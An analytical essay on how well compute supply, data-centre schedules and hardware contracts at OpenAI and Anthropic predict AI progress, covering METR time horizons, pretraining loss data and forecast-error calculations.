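OpenAI's spending plans have moved both down and up. In February 2026 it gave investors a target of about $600 billion for compute by 2030, which it presented as scaling back earlier ambitions. A July presentation put the figure at $856 billion, though Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, cautions that this figure includes infrastructure and may cover more than the earlier one. In August OpenAI forecast $750 billion.

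Individual projects have changed just as much. OpenAI dropped a plan to expand Abilene to 2.1 gigawatts, and in December 2025 Oracle moved several of OpenAI's delivery dates from 2027 to 2028. MEED's *Big Tech struggles to deliver data centre promises* reports that the Stargate partners also halted sites in Britain and Norway. Yet in August 2026 OpenAI leased a campus from SoftBank's SB Energy. *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy* (Deutscher, 2026) puts its capacity at 10 gigawatts, while *NVIDIA Backs OpenAI’s Gigantic 8GW Ohio AI Mega-Campus In Restructured Deal* (Lilly, 2026) describes what seems to be the same project as 8 gigawatts. Nvidia's support covers only a first phase of 4.25 gigawatts, so a forecast that uses the headline number may include roughly twice the capacity that has firm backing.

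After the midterms, OpenAI discussed revising its capacity expectations for 2027, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI weighs reviewing data center plans for 2027* (2026). The same week, its finance chief, Sarah Friar, said the company would keep building. Both can be true if OpenAI keeps its sites but changes their dates.

Anthropic has mostly revised its plans upwards. In December 2025 it told investors it would spend $180 billion on renting servers through 2029. By early September 2026 it had signed deals worth up to $517 billion, as 龙 points out. These deals run for about a decade, so the two totals cover different periods. But Anthropic expects to spend about $451.6 billion of the commitments in its November filing before 2030, two and a half times the December figure. Some of this will pay for buildings instead of servers, but the December plan was clearly out of date within nine months.

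OpenAI's April memo also estimated that Anthropic would have 3 to 4 gigawatts at the end of 2026. OpenAI had an interest in a low number, but the estimate wasn't unreasonable given what was public. By late May, after Anthropic had made deals with Amazon, Google, CoreWeave and SpaceX, some outside forecasters expected 5 to 6 gigawatts. Someone who read Anthropic's contracts carefully in early April could have underestimated its year-end capacity by a third, with less than nine months to go.

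### When delays come together

Suppose a developer expects five sites of 1 gigawatt each by the end of the year, and each has a 30% chance of missing that date. The expected capacity is 5 × 0.7 = 3.5 gigawatts. How far the result is likely to fall from 3.5 depends on whether the sites tend to be late together. If n is the number of sites, p the chance that each is late and ρ the correlation between any two delays, the standard deviation in gigawatts is

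√[n × p × (1 − p) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ)].

If the delays are independent, ρ is 0 and the standard deviation is √1.05, or about 1 gigawatt. If a single cause delays all the sites or none, ρ is 1 and the standard deviation is about 2.3 gigawatts.

| | Independent delays | One shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| Expected capacity | 3.5 GW | 3.5 GW |
| Standard deviation | 1.0 GW | 2.3 GW |
| Chance that all five open on time | 17% | 70% |
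| Chance that none opens on time | 0.2% | 30% |

Splitting the same capacity among more sites helps only against independent delays. With twenty sites of 0.25 gigawatts each, the standard deviation falls from 1 gigawatt to 0.5 if delays are independent, but stays at 2.3 if they share one cause. At a correlation of 0.3, it falls only from 1.5 to 1.3. Real sites open in parts, as the one in New Jersey did, so counting a late site as zero exaggerates the standard deviation in every case.

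Delays at different sites are very likely to be somewhat correlated, because the sites depend on the same few makers of chips, memory, transformers and turbines. A redesign of one Nvidia product can delay every building waiting for it. Stargate's Texas sites share a grid operator, and the state will soon have a governor who wants tighter scrutiny. A fall in AI shares or a rise in interest rates would make borrowing harder for many smaller builders at the same time.

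Even a short delay causes a large shortfall if it affects a developer's whole schedule. If the developer's computing power is growing fourfold a year, a three-month delay would leave it with 29% less than planned on any given date, and a six-month delay would leave it with half the planned amount.

Shortages can also help some buyers, because what one buyer loses often goes to another. When an order for electrical equipment falls through, the manufacturer gives the slot to the next customer in a years-long queue. Anthropic recently took over another company's orders for 1.7 gigawatts of gas generators (Hong, 2026, *Anthropic inks $3.4 billion deal for gas-powered data centers*). After OpenAI gave up its expansion at Abilene, Microsoft arranged to use 900 megawatts next door.

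Such transfers make the industry's total easier to forecast than any one developer's share. If two developers each expect 6 gigawatts out of a world total of 40, and 1 gigawatt passes from one to the other, the total stays the same, but one developer gets 17% less than it expected and the other 17% more. SemiAnalysis could therefore leave its total for 2026 almost unchanged while it pushed its forecast for one campus back to 2029. The developer waiting for that campus has to find the capacity elsewhere, probably by outbidding someone who had counted on it.

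## How well does compute predict capability?

An outsider who knew exactly how many working chips OpenAI would have in every month until 2030 would still have to guess how much of that compute would go into training, how fast efficiency would improve, and what a model with a given effective compute could do. Researchers have tried to forecast AI from compute since at least 2020. Data that OpenAI and Anthropic published in late 2026 make it easier to check how well such forecasts work.

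### Early forecasts

The best-known early attempt to forecast AI capability from compute is a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, then at the funder Open Philanthropy. Cotra estimated how much compute it would take to train a transformative AI system, one that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Most of the estimates came from biology. The lowest was the computation a human brain does as a person grows up, about 10^24 FLOP, and the highest was the computation done by every nervous system in evolutionary history, about 10^41 FLOP. Cotra gave each estimate a probability and projected when a developer could afford that much compute. The median date was around 2050, and in 2022 Cotra moved it to around 2040.

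Cotra's forecast assumed that enough effective compute would produce the predicted capability, and that efficiency improves at a steady pace regardless of chip supply. It projected that the compute needed for a given result would halve every two to three years. At one halving every two and a half years, efficiency would have grown about fivefold between 2020 and 2026. If it really grew threefold a year, it grew 729-fold. A forecaster who knew the physical compute of 2026 exactly but used Cotra's rate would have underestimated effective compute by a factor of about 140.

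Later forecasters mostly extrapolated from test scores instead. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) tested how well six methods would have predicted scores that were already known. Some methods predicted a benchmark score directly from training compute or release date. Others first predicted a general measure of ability and then the score. For their own forecasts, they chose a method that starts from the release date. The date stands in for compute, efficiency and everything else that has improved over time, so the method works well as long as these all keep improving at the same pace. It can't be used to predict what would happen if the supply of chips slowed.

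### What a compute slowdown would do

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, built a model for that case. It forecasts METR's time horizon, the length of software task, in human working time, that an AI agent completes half the time. The model has two equations:

Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ.

Y is the time horizon, A is algorithmic efficiency, C is training compute and E is experiment compute. In the first equation, the time horizon depends only on effective compute. In the second, researchers find better methods by running experiments, and λ sets how much extra experiments help. A positive β means each percentage gain in efficiency is harder to find than the last.

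Dividing the second equation by A shows that the growth rate of efficiency is proportional to E^λ / A^β. This rate stays steady only if E^λ rises as fast as A^β, so in the long run

growth rate of A = (λ/β) × growth rate of E.

Slower compute growth therefore slows the growth of both training runs and the efficiency that multiplies them. Suppose compute has been growing fourfold a year and efficiency threefold, so effective compute has been growing twelvefold. If compute growth falls to twofold a year, which is half its old pace on a log scale, efficiency growth also halves on that scale, to about 1.7-fold. Effective compute then grows about 3.5-fold a year, compared with sixfold if efficiency had kept its old pace.

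Freezing E completely slows progress more. If β equals 1, efficiency then rises by the same absolute amount each year instead of multiplying. If efficiency had been tripling every year before the freeze, it would be about 4.3 times as high after three years, compared with 27 times if it had kept tripling.

Whitfill and colleagues use two observations to infer the form of F, the function that relates effective compute to time horizon. The time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, and OpenAI's spending on research compute, converted to FLOP, also grew at a steady rate. In their model, both can hold only if F is a power law, meaning that each tenfold increase in effective compute multiplies the time horizon by the same factor. Halving the growth rate of compute would therefore halve the growth rate of the time horizon.

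Whitfill and colleagues tested the power law on two families of models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the models differ in training compute but share nearly the same methods. A single slope on a log scale explained 91% of the variation left after allowing for differences between families and benchmarks, and 95% after also correcting for models with an inefficient balance of size and data. The fit covers about a 10,000-fold range of compute, but the line flattens slightly at the top, and the researchers don't consider the evidence decisive.

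The forecast uses OpenAI's projection of its compute spending, in which growth slows from about 2028. Agents would then complete tasks that take a person a month, with 50% reliability, in 2033 instead of 2029, the date the trend implies. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress toward them happens after the slowdown. For example, if growth halves at the start of 2028, a milestone due at the start of 2029 arrives one year late, and one due at the start of 2032 arrives four years late.

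These projected delays depend on treating compute as the cause of progress. Compute and the time horizon both rose steadily until 2025, but so did the number of researchers and spending on data, so we can't tell from these trends what would have happened if only compute growth had slowed. The model leaves out research labour, both human and AI, and so rules out a software-only explosion by assumption. An appendix adds human researchers and finds the same result if growth in their number slows along with compute growth. If AI systems keep getting better at research while growth in the chip supply slows, the real delays will be shorter.

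### The time horizon sped up

The assumption of steady growth has already failed. *METR Time Horizons*, an online commentary on METR's updated estimates, reports that the time horizon of recent AI models doubled about every three and a half months. That is roughly tenfold growth a year, compared with 3.3-fold on the old trend. For the model to explain this, the growth rate of compute would also have had to double. OpenAI's electric power roughly tripled in both 2024 and 2025, so its growth rate stayed about the same.

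Forecasts of the time horizon now depend as much on its current doubling time as on how much compute growth slows. Under OpenAI's plan for 2030, its power use grows about 1.7-fold a year, down from threefold. Computing per watt also rose about 1.4-fold in 2025. If that improvement continues, OpenAI's compute growth falls from about 4.2-fold a year to 2.4-fold, and the time horizon grows at about 60% of its previous pace. A doubling time of seven months would then lengthen to almost twelve, and one of three and a half months to less than six.

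Part of the speed-up may come from the way METR measures difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems from 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the log of the time people take. It found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes. A model's horizon can therefore grow from 3 minutes to 30 with little real improvement, while growing from 30 minutes to 5 hours takes much more. Frontier models passed through most of this easy range in 2023 and 2024. Their horizons kept growing quickly in 2025, when they were well beyond it, so this can't be the whole explanation.

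METR's estimate of how fast time horizons grow is also more reliable than its estimates of the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) added the uncertainty in how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, though one untested bias could still affect it. But if METR's human testers were systematically faster or slower than typical professionals, the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that large would shift the date of any milestone by about four months if the doubling time is three and a half months, and by more than eight months if it is seven.

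### OpenAI's loss data

Pretraining loss should be the easiest thing to predict from compute, because the scaling law connects the two directly. The loss, or log-perplexity, is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). A loss of 0.91 means that the geometric average of those probabilities was about 40%.

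overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives most of the following figures, which OpenAI measured on its own code. The figure for the unreleased model comes from 自由時報's *OpenAI公開內部模型數據0.732 首席科學家示警AI最快2027年加速自我研發* (2026), a Taiwanese news report.

| Model | Loss | Average probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
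| The model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.732 | 48% |
| Where OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% |

Progress toward these levels was very uneven. According to Techkoll's Swedish news report *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR found a sevenfold acceleration in early 2026, from 0.022 a year to 0.156, but the estimate rests on only 13 models and ranges from fourfold to tenfold depending on how METR fits the trend. Mowshowitz observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and began to improve again with GPT-5.3.

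Some of the flat stretch could be an artefact, because OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Mowshowitz notes a concern that the chart doesn't correct for this. If each new token held 3% more text, an equally good model's loss per token would rise by about 3%, or 0.027, which is more than a year of progress at the old rate. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the whole curve is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts it, though OpenAI admits that its test set is small. A tokenizer change in 2024 could hide progress in that year but couldn't produce a steep fall in 2026.

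Converting the losses into compute is also hard because the result depends on the assumed floor. With the 2020 exponent of 0.05, going from GPT-4's 0.91 to 0.76 takes about 37 times the effective compute if the floor on this code is zero, and about 1,000 times if it is 0.4. Training compute that grew fivefold a year would have risen about 280-fold between GPT-4 and late 2026, before any gain in efficiency. The total fall in loss is therefore about what a forecaster might have expected from compute, but its timing was surprising.

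### Why did the loss start to fall faster?

OpenAI may have trained much larger models, or its methods may have improved much faster, perhaps because AI was helping to develop them. Tenobrus, a METR staff member whom Mowshowitz quotes, thinks much of the acceleration in AI research comes from using compute more efficiently rather than from having more of it. Raschka wants to see the same data plotted against training FLOP, which would distinguish the two explanations. The 2026 points would lie further right on the old curve if OpenAI had only trained larger models, and below the curve if it had found better methods.

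In *gw's Shortform*, an online comment, gw (2026) offers a third explanation, which doesn't require a recent leap in research. gw argues that OpenAI tried and failed for two years to scale up pretraining, while it kept buying chips and finding improvements that it couldn't yet combine in a large model. Once OpenAI solved the training problems, it could use the accumulated research and the spare compute at once. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described the model codenamed Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming together. gw estimates that five to six months passed between Spud and the model behind GPT-6.2 Astra, which left time for successive scale-ups, since outsiders usually estimate that the largest runs take three to four months. gw considers this the leading explanation and criticises METR for leaving it out.

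The evidence is thin in places. An executive has an incentive to describe a new model as the product of years of work, and gw mostly presents OpenAI's failures as common knowledge. GPT-4.5 also complicates the argument. It was larger than its predecessors, came out in February 2025, and had about the same loss as GPT-5.5, which came out more than a year later. OpenAI could evidently get a low loss from a big model before 2026, but it then went back to models with higher losses. The cost of serving a very large model may have been as much of an obstacle as training it.

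Anthropic's data fit gw's account fairly well. Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve in December 2026 in response to OpenAI's. According to Techkoll, METR finds that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's. METR thinks part of the difference may be that Anthropic's loss kept declining before 2026 while OpenAI's was nearly flat. On gw's account, a developer with no backlog should show a smaller break, as Anthropic does. The two companies measured loss on different data, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable. The smaller break also doesn't rule out faster research at both companies.

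The next year should help show whether OpenAI was catching up in 2026 or can keep up its new pace. Between GPT-3.5 and the unreleased model of November 2026, its loss fell by about 0.06 a year on average. If OpenAI was catching up, the pace should drop back towards that average, and getting from 0.732 to 0.70 would take about six months. If the new pace lasts, the same drop would take two and a half months. At the pace before 2026, it would take almost a year and a half.

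### Loss is not capability

Even someone who could forecast a model's loss perfectly would not know from that what the model could do. After OpenAI published its chart, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky said that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss.

Reinforcement learning widens this gap. o3 had about the same loss as GPT-4o but scored far higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and much of that lead came from reinforcement learning, which taught o3 to reason at length before answering. Lorica puts the lead at 22 points, but Epoch AI lists the models at 147.1 and 128.8, a difference of about 18. The best non-reasoning models improved by only 6 points a year, so either lead is large. By comparison, GPT-4.5, which had a bigger pretraining run and a lower loss than GPT-4o, scored 137.6, about 9 points above GPT-4o.

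Kaplan reports the same pattern at Anthropic, where large-scale reinforcement learning greatly increased capability, including scores on Epoch's index, but hardly changed the loss. The loss stayed nearly the same partly by definition, because developers measure it before reinforcement learning begins.

The index and the loss consequently sped up at different times.

| Measure | When it sped up | Change |
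|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index, best model | April 2024 | 90% faster |
| METR time horizon | October 2024 | 40% faster |
| Anthropic's models on the index | Late 2025 | About twice as fast |
| OpenAI's pretraining loss | February 2026 | Four to ten times as fast |
| Anthropic's pretraining loss | 2026 | Faster, but less clearly |

The two 2024 dates come from Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, and the Anthropic estimate on the index comes from nostalgebraist. The 40% figure for time horizons is well below the later estimate, in which the pace doubled.

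Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether progress really sped up in 2024. It fitted eight kinds of curve, from a straight line to one that reaches infinity in finite time, to part of the data on each of four measures, then checked how well each curve predicted the next six months. Progress had clearly sped up on three of the measures: the index, the time horizon and a set of mathematics tests. The best fit used separate straight lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast.

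The fourth measure, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers haven't used reinforcement learning to train models for such conditions. The three measures that showed acceleration consist mostly of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works best. So they are less independent of one another than they seem, and progress in other kinds of work may have sped up less.

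### Why the index missed the break of 2026

If a lower loss makes a model more capable, OpenAI's steep improvement in 2026 should have raised its scores. Its main models gained about 10 index points a year from o3 to GPT-5.2, and about 13 a year from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026. Each score has an uncertainty of several points, so the pace may not have changed. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes METR's own index, which shows no break at that time.

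Techkoll reports an explanation that METR's Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich proposed in a note of 5 December. Models differ in how well they predict text and in how much they gain from writing more tokens before they answer. Both indices let a model write as much as it needs, so a developer can raise its scores by improving either ability. The balance between the two has changed over time in OpenAI's models. METR calls this only a possible explanation, and the note had less review than its full reports.

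The explanation depends on a coincidence. From 2024 to 2025, OpenAI's scores rose quickly while its loss barely changed, so the gains must have come mostly from better use of tokens. In 2026 the loss began to fall as well. For the scores to keep rising at about the same pace, the gains from better use of tokens must have slowed at about the same time. That could have happened if OpenAI moved staff and chips from reinforcement learning back to pretraining. The indices may also measure new abilities poorly, since being able to prove a famous conjecture doesn't raise a model's score on a test it had already nearly mastered.

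Testing models under a fixed output limit would help test METR's idea. If the idea is right, models limited to a few tokens should show little improvement in 2024 and a clear acceleration in 2026. WeirdML limits attempts instead of tokens, but its steady trend through the reasoning boom fits the prediction for 2024.

### Could anyone have foreseen these changes from compute?

The change in 2024 wasn't predictable from the number of chips, because compute was growing at about its usual pace when OpenAI found a new way to use it. Someone who started from GPT-4o in May 2024 and assumed 6 index points a year would have forecast about 141 for June 2026. The best model that month, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 162.5. Knowing the exact number of chips wouldn't have reduced this error much, because the forecaster lacked information about methods.

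Simple extrapolation did much better once reasoning models existed. A line from o1-mini in September 2024 to o3 in April 2025 rises by nearly 18 points a year and gives about 167 for June 2026. That is 5 points too high, about a quarter of the error from extrapolating before reasoning models, and it requires no compute data. But the forecast covers a shorter period, and it worked because nothing as important as reasoning models arrived in the meantime.

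Knowing about compute might have helped a little more in predicting Anthropic's acceleration in late 2025. dprkay redrew METR's chart of Anthropic's models and found that the data fit a jump when the Mythos models, Anthropic's largest, arrived, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before. Someone who knew that Anthropic was about to train a much larger model could have expected the jump, but the steeper slope would still have surprised them. In its assessment, METR rejects the idea that there was only a jump.

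OpenAI's 2026 break was the most predictable in size and the least predictable in date. During 2025 the company's stock of chips grew about 4.5-fold, while its models' losses stayed close to GPT-4's. Anyone who saw both figures could have concluded that a large improvement was available if OpenAI managed to use those chips for a bigger pretraining run. But they couldn't have told from the number of chips whether that would happen in 2026 or 2028. Nobody outside OpenAI could make the comparison at the time, because the company didn't publish the losses until nine months after the break.

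## Do advance commitments narrow forecasts of AI progress?

Advance hardware contracts can reduce uncertainty about compute, which narrows forecasts of AI progress a little, though less than the sums involved might suggest. The contracts cover chips, not methods, so a forecaster couldn't have used them to predict when OpenAI's pretraining loss would begin to fall faster.

### What is already settled

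Chipmakers and their customers have already determined most of the computing power that can be added in 2027. TSMC's leading production lines are full, and a new fab takes years to open. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI, and a jump to fivefold would need factories that don't exist. In early 2026, when the host of the Dwarkesh Podcast asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about ordering $10 trillion of compute, Amodei's first objection was that nobody could produce that much for mid-2027.

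This ceiling constrains a single developer much less than it constrains the world. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. If a developer went from 15% to 50% in a year when the world's total grew 2.6-fold, its own compute would grow almost ninefold. The supply of chips alone wouldn't prevent this, but the developer would have to outbid many other buyers.

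The ceiling is also firm for only a year or two. On the podcast, Amodei guessed, doing the sum in his head, that the industry was building 10 to 15 gigawatts in 2026 and would triple that every year, to around 300 gigawatts in 2029. If instead the computing power sold keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, and computing per watt keeps growing 1.4-fold a year, as it did at OpenAI in 2025, the industry would add only about 70 gigawatts in 2029. After three years, two reasonable extrapolations differ by a factor of about four.

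Binding payments set a minimum for a developer's compute. Anthropic owes $70.7 billion in the year that began in October 2026. If its compute bill kept growing fourfold a year from the third quarter's $9.9 billion, it would spend roughly $100 billion over the same period. It has therefore already committed to about 70% of that amount, although it or its suppliers can cancel a small part of the commitment.

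Advance commitments put less of a floor under forecasts for later years. The filing that Forlini describes lists $417 billion of deals that start in 2026 or 2027, but only $125 billion to $150 billion of deals that start between 2028 and 2031. Anthropic may not have signed its later contracts yet, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean that it plans to slow down in 2028. The investment research firm 22V Research (2026) added up Anthropic's deals and got a path from 2 gigawatts at the start of 2026 to over 30 by the end of the decade, with 5 gigawatts of demand through Broadcom in 2027 and 10 in 2028. The firm admits that the timing could be imprecise. On that path, Anthropic's power use would not quite double each year, whereas OpenAI's has recently tripled, so the path makes more sense as a minimum than as a forecast.

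Delivery schedules help outsiders estimate how soon a company could release a model trained on new hardware. Lenders expect to have paid for most of Anthropic's leased TPU racks by summer 2027, according to Epoch AI. If a gigawatt of these TPUs does as much computing as a gigawatt of Nvidia's GB200s, the racks will have the computing power of about 1.2 million H100s. A 90-day training run on all the racks at 40% utilisation would use almost 4 × 10^27 FLOP. On this schedule, Anthropic is unlikely to release a model trained on all of them much before the end of 2027.

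### What a contract leaves open

Anthropic almost certainly won't use all those racks for one run, since most research compute goes to other work. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* adds evidence from MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers that had recently gone public. A delivery schedule therefore gives the earliest date for a larger run, but the developer may use the chips for something else, as OpenAI seems to have done in 2025.

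An outsider also can't tell from a contract how the buyer will divide its chips between research and customers. According to Amodei, the buyer doesn't fully know either, because it chooses the total before demand determines the split. In his hypothetical example, a company pays $100 billion a year for compute and plans to use half for training. If demand is lower than expected, more than half goes to research, so the company trains stronger models but loses money. If demand is higher, the company makes a larger profit but has less compute for research.

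Krishna Rao, Anthropic's chief financial officer, described a firmer policy in a May 2026 interview, transcribed in Sozai's *Inside Anthropic's $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment*. Anthropic sets a minimum amount of compute for model development and won't go below it, even if that makes customers harder to serve. Teams make the case for how they would use the rest, and the company can reallocate chips fairly quickly.

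The first half of 2026 fits Rao's account better than Amodei's. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic's second-quarter revenue was nearly 15 times what it had been a year earlier, while its compute costs had only quadrupled. On Amodei's account, such a surge in demand should have left less compute for research. But Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, puts the compute bill for the half-year at $8.9 billion and estimates that less than a third of it went on serving customers, compared with about 40% in 2025 according to Epoch AI's figures.

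Accounts of this filing differ. Kahn gives $9.7 billion for the computing and infrastructure costs of research alone, which is more than Downing's total for everything. Downing's total is more consistent with the $5.6 billion that Anthropic spent on compute in the second quarter, and Kahn's figure may include other research costs. Kahn also puts the cost of serving customers at $2.4 billion. If that is right, serving customers made up 27% of Downing's total and research at most 73%.

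Research's share of Anthropic's compute rose from 60% to perhaps 73% within about a year. The year before, research's share of OpenAI's compute had fallen from 74% to around half. Someone who knew both companies' total compute exactly but assumed the split would stay the same would have overestimated OpenAI's research compute by almost 50% and underestimated Anthropic's by nearly a fifth.

A financial shock is less likely than a change in the split but would do more damage. Because developers share lenders and suppliers, it could end many contracts at once. Suppose there is a 5% chance each year that funding collapses and a developer gets only a third of the compute it contracted for. This risk barely affects a one-year forecast, but over seven years the chance of at least one collapse is about 30%.

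Binding contracts may make the worst outcomes worse. A company that rents by the month can rent less when revenue falls short, but a company with fixed payments has to keep paying or default. If it defaults, its chips will probably go to someone else. Long contracts make the most likely outcomes easier to predict but raise the chance that a developer loses most of its compute at once.

### Why buyers order more than they expect to need

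A newspaper seller has to decide in the morning how many papers to buy. If she buys too few, she loses sales, and if she buys too many, she is left with worthless paper. Economists call this the newsvendor problem. Let Cu be the cost of being one unit short and Co the cost of having one unit too many. An extra unit saves Cu if demand turns out to exceed the order, and wastes Co if it doesn't. The buyer should keep adding units until the two expected amounts are equal, which happens at this quantile of demand:

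Cu / (Cu + Co).

If a shortfall costs three times as much as idle capacity, the buyer orders enough for the 75th percentile of demand. That is 1.6 times the median forecast if the buyer thinks demand has about a two-thirds chance of falling within a factor of 2 of the median, and if errors follow a bell curve on a log scale. An outsider who mistakes the order for the buyer's median forecast will overestimate that forecast by 60%.

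Correcting for this is hard, because outsiders rarely know the two costs. An order for 8 gigawatts is consistent with very different beliefs:

| Cost of a shortfall compared with idle capacity | Percentile ordered | Median demand the buyer expects |
|---|---|---|
| Three times as high | 75th | 5.0 GW |
| Equal | 50th | 8.0 GW |
| A third as high | 25th | 12.8 GW |

Orders can also grow when the central forecast hasn't changed. If the buyer's uncertainty widens from a factor of 2 to a factor of 3, under the same rule it should order 2.1 times the median instead of 1.6. If easy cancellation halves the cost of idle capacity, the buyer should order for the 86th percentile, which is again about 2.1 times the median. Orders are therefore likely to overstate the buyer's expectations most when the contract is least binding.

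Anthropic's executives describe a similar rule. "If you buy too much compute, you go out of business," said Rao, who spends 30% to 40% of his time on compute. A company that buys too little, he said, can't serve its customers or stay at the frontier. Small differences in weekly or monthly growth compound into very different outcomes. Anthropic looks at a range of scenarios over one to two years, which Rao calls a cone of uncertainty, and aims towards the top end.

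Amodei puts more weight on the danger of buying too much compute. In December 2025 he called slow construction combined with uncertain demand a "real dilemma" and suggested that some companies were taking on too much risk, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic CEO Says Some Tech Firms Too Risky With AI Spending* (2025). On the podcast he explained that Anthropic's annualised revenue, then about $10 billion, had been growing tenfold a year and would reach $1 trillion at the end of 2027 if that continued. But if Anthropic bought $1 trillion a year of compute and revenue came to only $800 billion, it would go bankrupt. He said Anthropic had bought enough for "pretty strong upside worlds" but not for another full tenfold increase each year.

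These remarks fit an order above the median. But while the newsvendor in the textbook rule loses the same amount on every unsold paper, a developer can survive a moderate surplus, because its researchers will use the extra chips, but not a huge one. It should therefore aim high only within the range it can survive. As a result, orders for the largest amounts or the latest dates may understate what the buyer thinks could happen.

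Both men had motives for saying what they did. Amodei was distinguishing Anthropic from rivals that spend more, and Rao was speaking a few months before the company sold shares. Later results are a partial check on their claims. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) gives Anthropic's reported annualised revenue as $65 billion by the end of July. That was about seven times its level at the start of the year, whereas growth at a tenfold annual rate would have made it a little under four times. Anthropic had planned for rapid growth and still bought too little computing power. Amodei had said that a developer makes a profit when it has underestimated demand, and Anthropic made its first quarterly operating profit, $974 million, in the second quarter. His podcast host had noted that the company told investors to expect profits from 2028.

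The size of a hardware order mostly reflects what the buyer expects to sell. Amodei pointed out that research has steeply diminishing returns to compute, so a company already spending $50 billion a year on research compute may get more from spending the next $20 billion on serving customers or hiring engineers. If Anthropic decides this way, its expected revenue largely determines the last few gigawatts it orders. Revenue depends on how good the models are, and a developer has seen models that outsiders haven't, so an unexpectedly large order is some evidence of progress. But a developer could also order more because financing is cheap or because it fears a rival.

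### A one-year forecast

Suppose a forecaster expects a developer's compute to grow fourfold over the next year and its algorithmic efficiency threefold, so that effective compute grows twelvefold. Without contracts, the forecaster's typical error is a factor of 1.8 for compute and 2 for efficiency, meaning that about two outcomes in three fall within that factor of the forecast in either direction. If the errors are independent, they combine on a log scale:

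combined error = exp √[(ln 1.8)² + (ln 2)²] ≈ 2.5.

Now let contracts and delivery schedules cut the compute error to 1.3:

combined error = exp √[(ln 1.3)² + (ln 2)²] ≈ 2.1.

Advance hardware contracts narrow the likely range for annual growth in effective compute from 5–30 times to 6–25 times. At twelvefold growth a year, this reduces the typical error from about 4.4 months of progress to 3.6, a difference of three or four weeks. Even perfect knowledge of compute would only reduce the combined error in effective compute to a factor of 2.

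All three inputs are assumptions, but recent experience offers a rough check on them. Outside estimates of Anthropic's year-end power differed by a factor of about 1.6 between April and late May 2026, close to the assumed 1.8. The contract figure of 1.3 looks optimistic for a single developer, because for a company growing fourfold a year it corresponds to a typical delay of just over two months, and many sites are later than that. The factor of 2 for efficiency is also optimistic, since the guess in Epoch AI's newsletter, an 80% range from twofold to fiftyfold, implies a typical error of about 3.5. With that figure, contracts would reduce the combined error only from 4.0 to 3.6.

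The calculation also leaves out how companies split computing power between research and serving customers. If that adds an error of 1.4, which is modest given how much the split has changed at OpenAI and Anthropic, contracts reduce the total error from 2.6 to 2.3.

Forecast errors for compute and efficiency may be correlated. Researchers need chips to find better methods, so a developer that gets fewer chips than expected will probably also find fewer efficiency gains, which would make the correlation positive. It could also be negative, if a shortage pushes developers to look harder for more efficient methods. To the extent that the two are correlated, a forecaster who knows more about compute also knows more about efficiency, and the last column accounts for this.

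| Correlation between the errors | Combined error without contracts | Combined error with contracts |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| 0 | 2.5 | 2.1 |
| 0.5 | 3.0 | 2.1 |

Contracts are most useful when the errors in the two forecasts are positively correlated, because one piece of information then improves both. They add very little if the correlation is negative, since the errors would have partly cancelled anyway. The correlation is probably weak over a single year, because this year's methods come largely from experiments on last year's chips, but it is more likely to be positive over several years.

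### Three years and seven years ahead

Forecast errors accumulate over longer periods, and contracts cover a smaller share of those periods. Suppose contracts cut the yearly compute error to 1.3 in the first year and to 1.5 in the second and third, when much of the capacity still depends on construction and financing, and don't reduce it from the fourth year on. The result depends heavily on whether each year's error is independent or the forecaster has the growth rates wrong and repeats the same mistake every year.

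| Horizon | Independent yearly errors: without contracts | With contracts | Same error every year: without contracts | With contracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2.5 | 2.1 | 2.5 | 2.1 |
| 3 years | 4.8 | 3.9 | 15 | 10 |
| 7 years | 11 | 9.7 | 580 | 380 |

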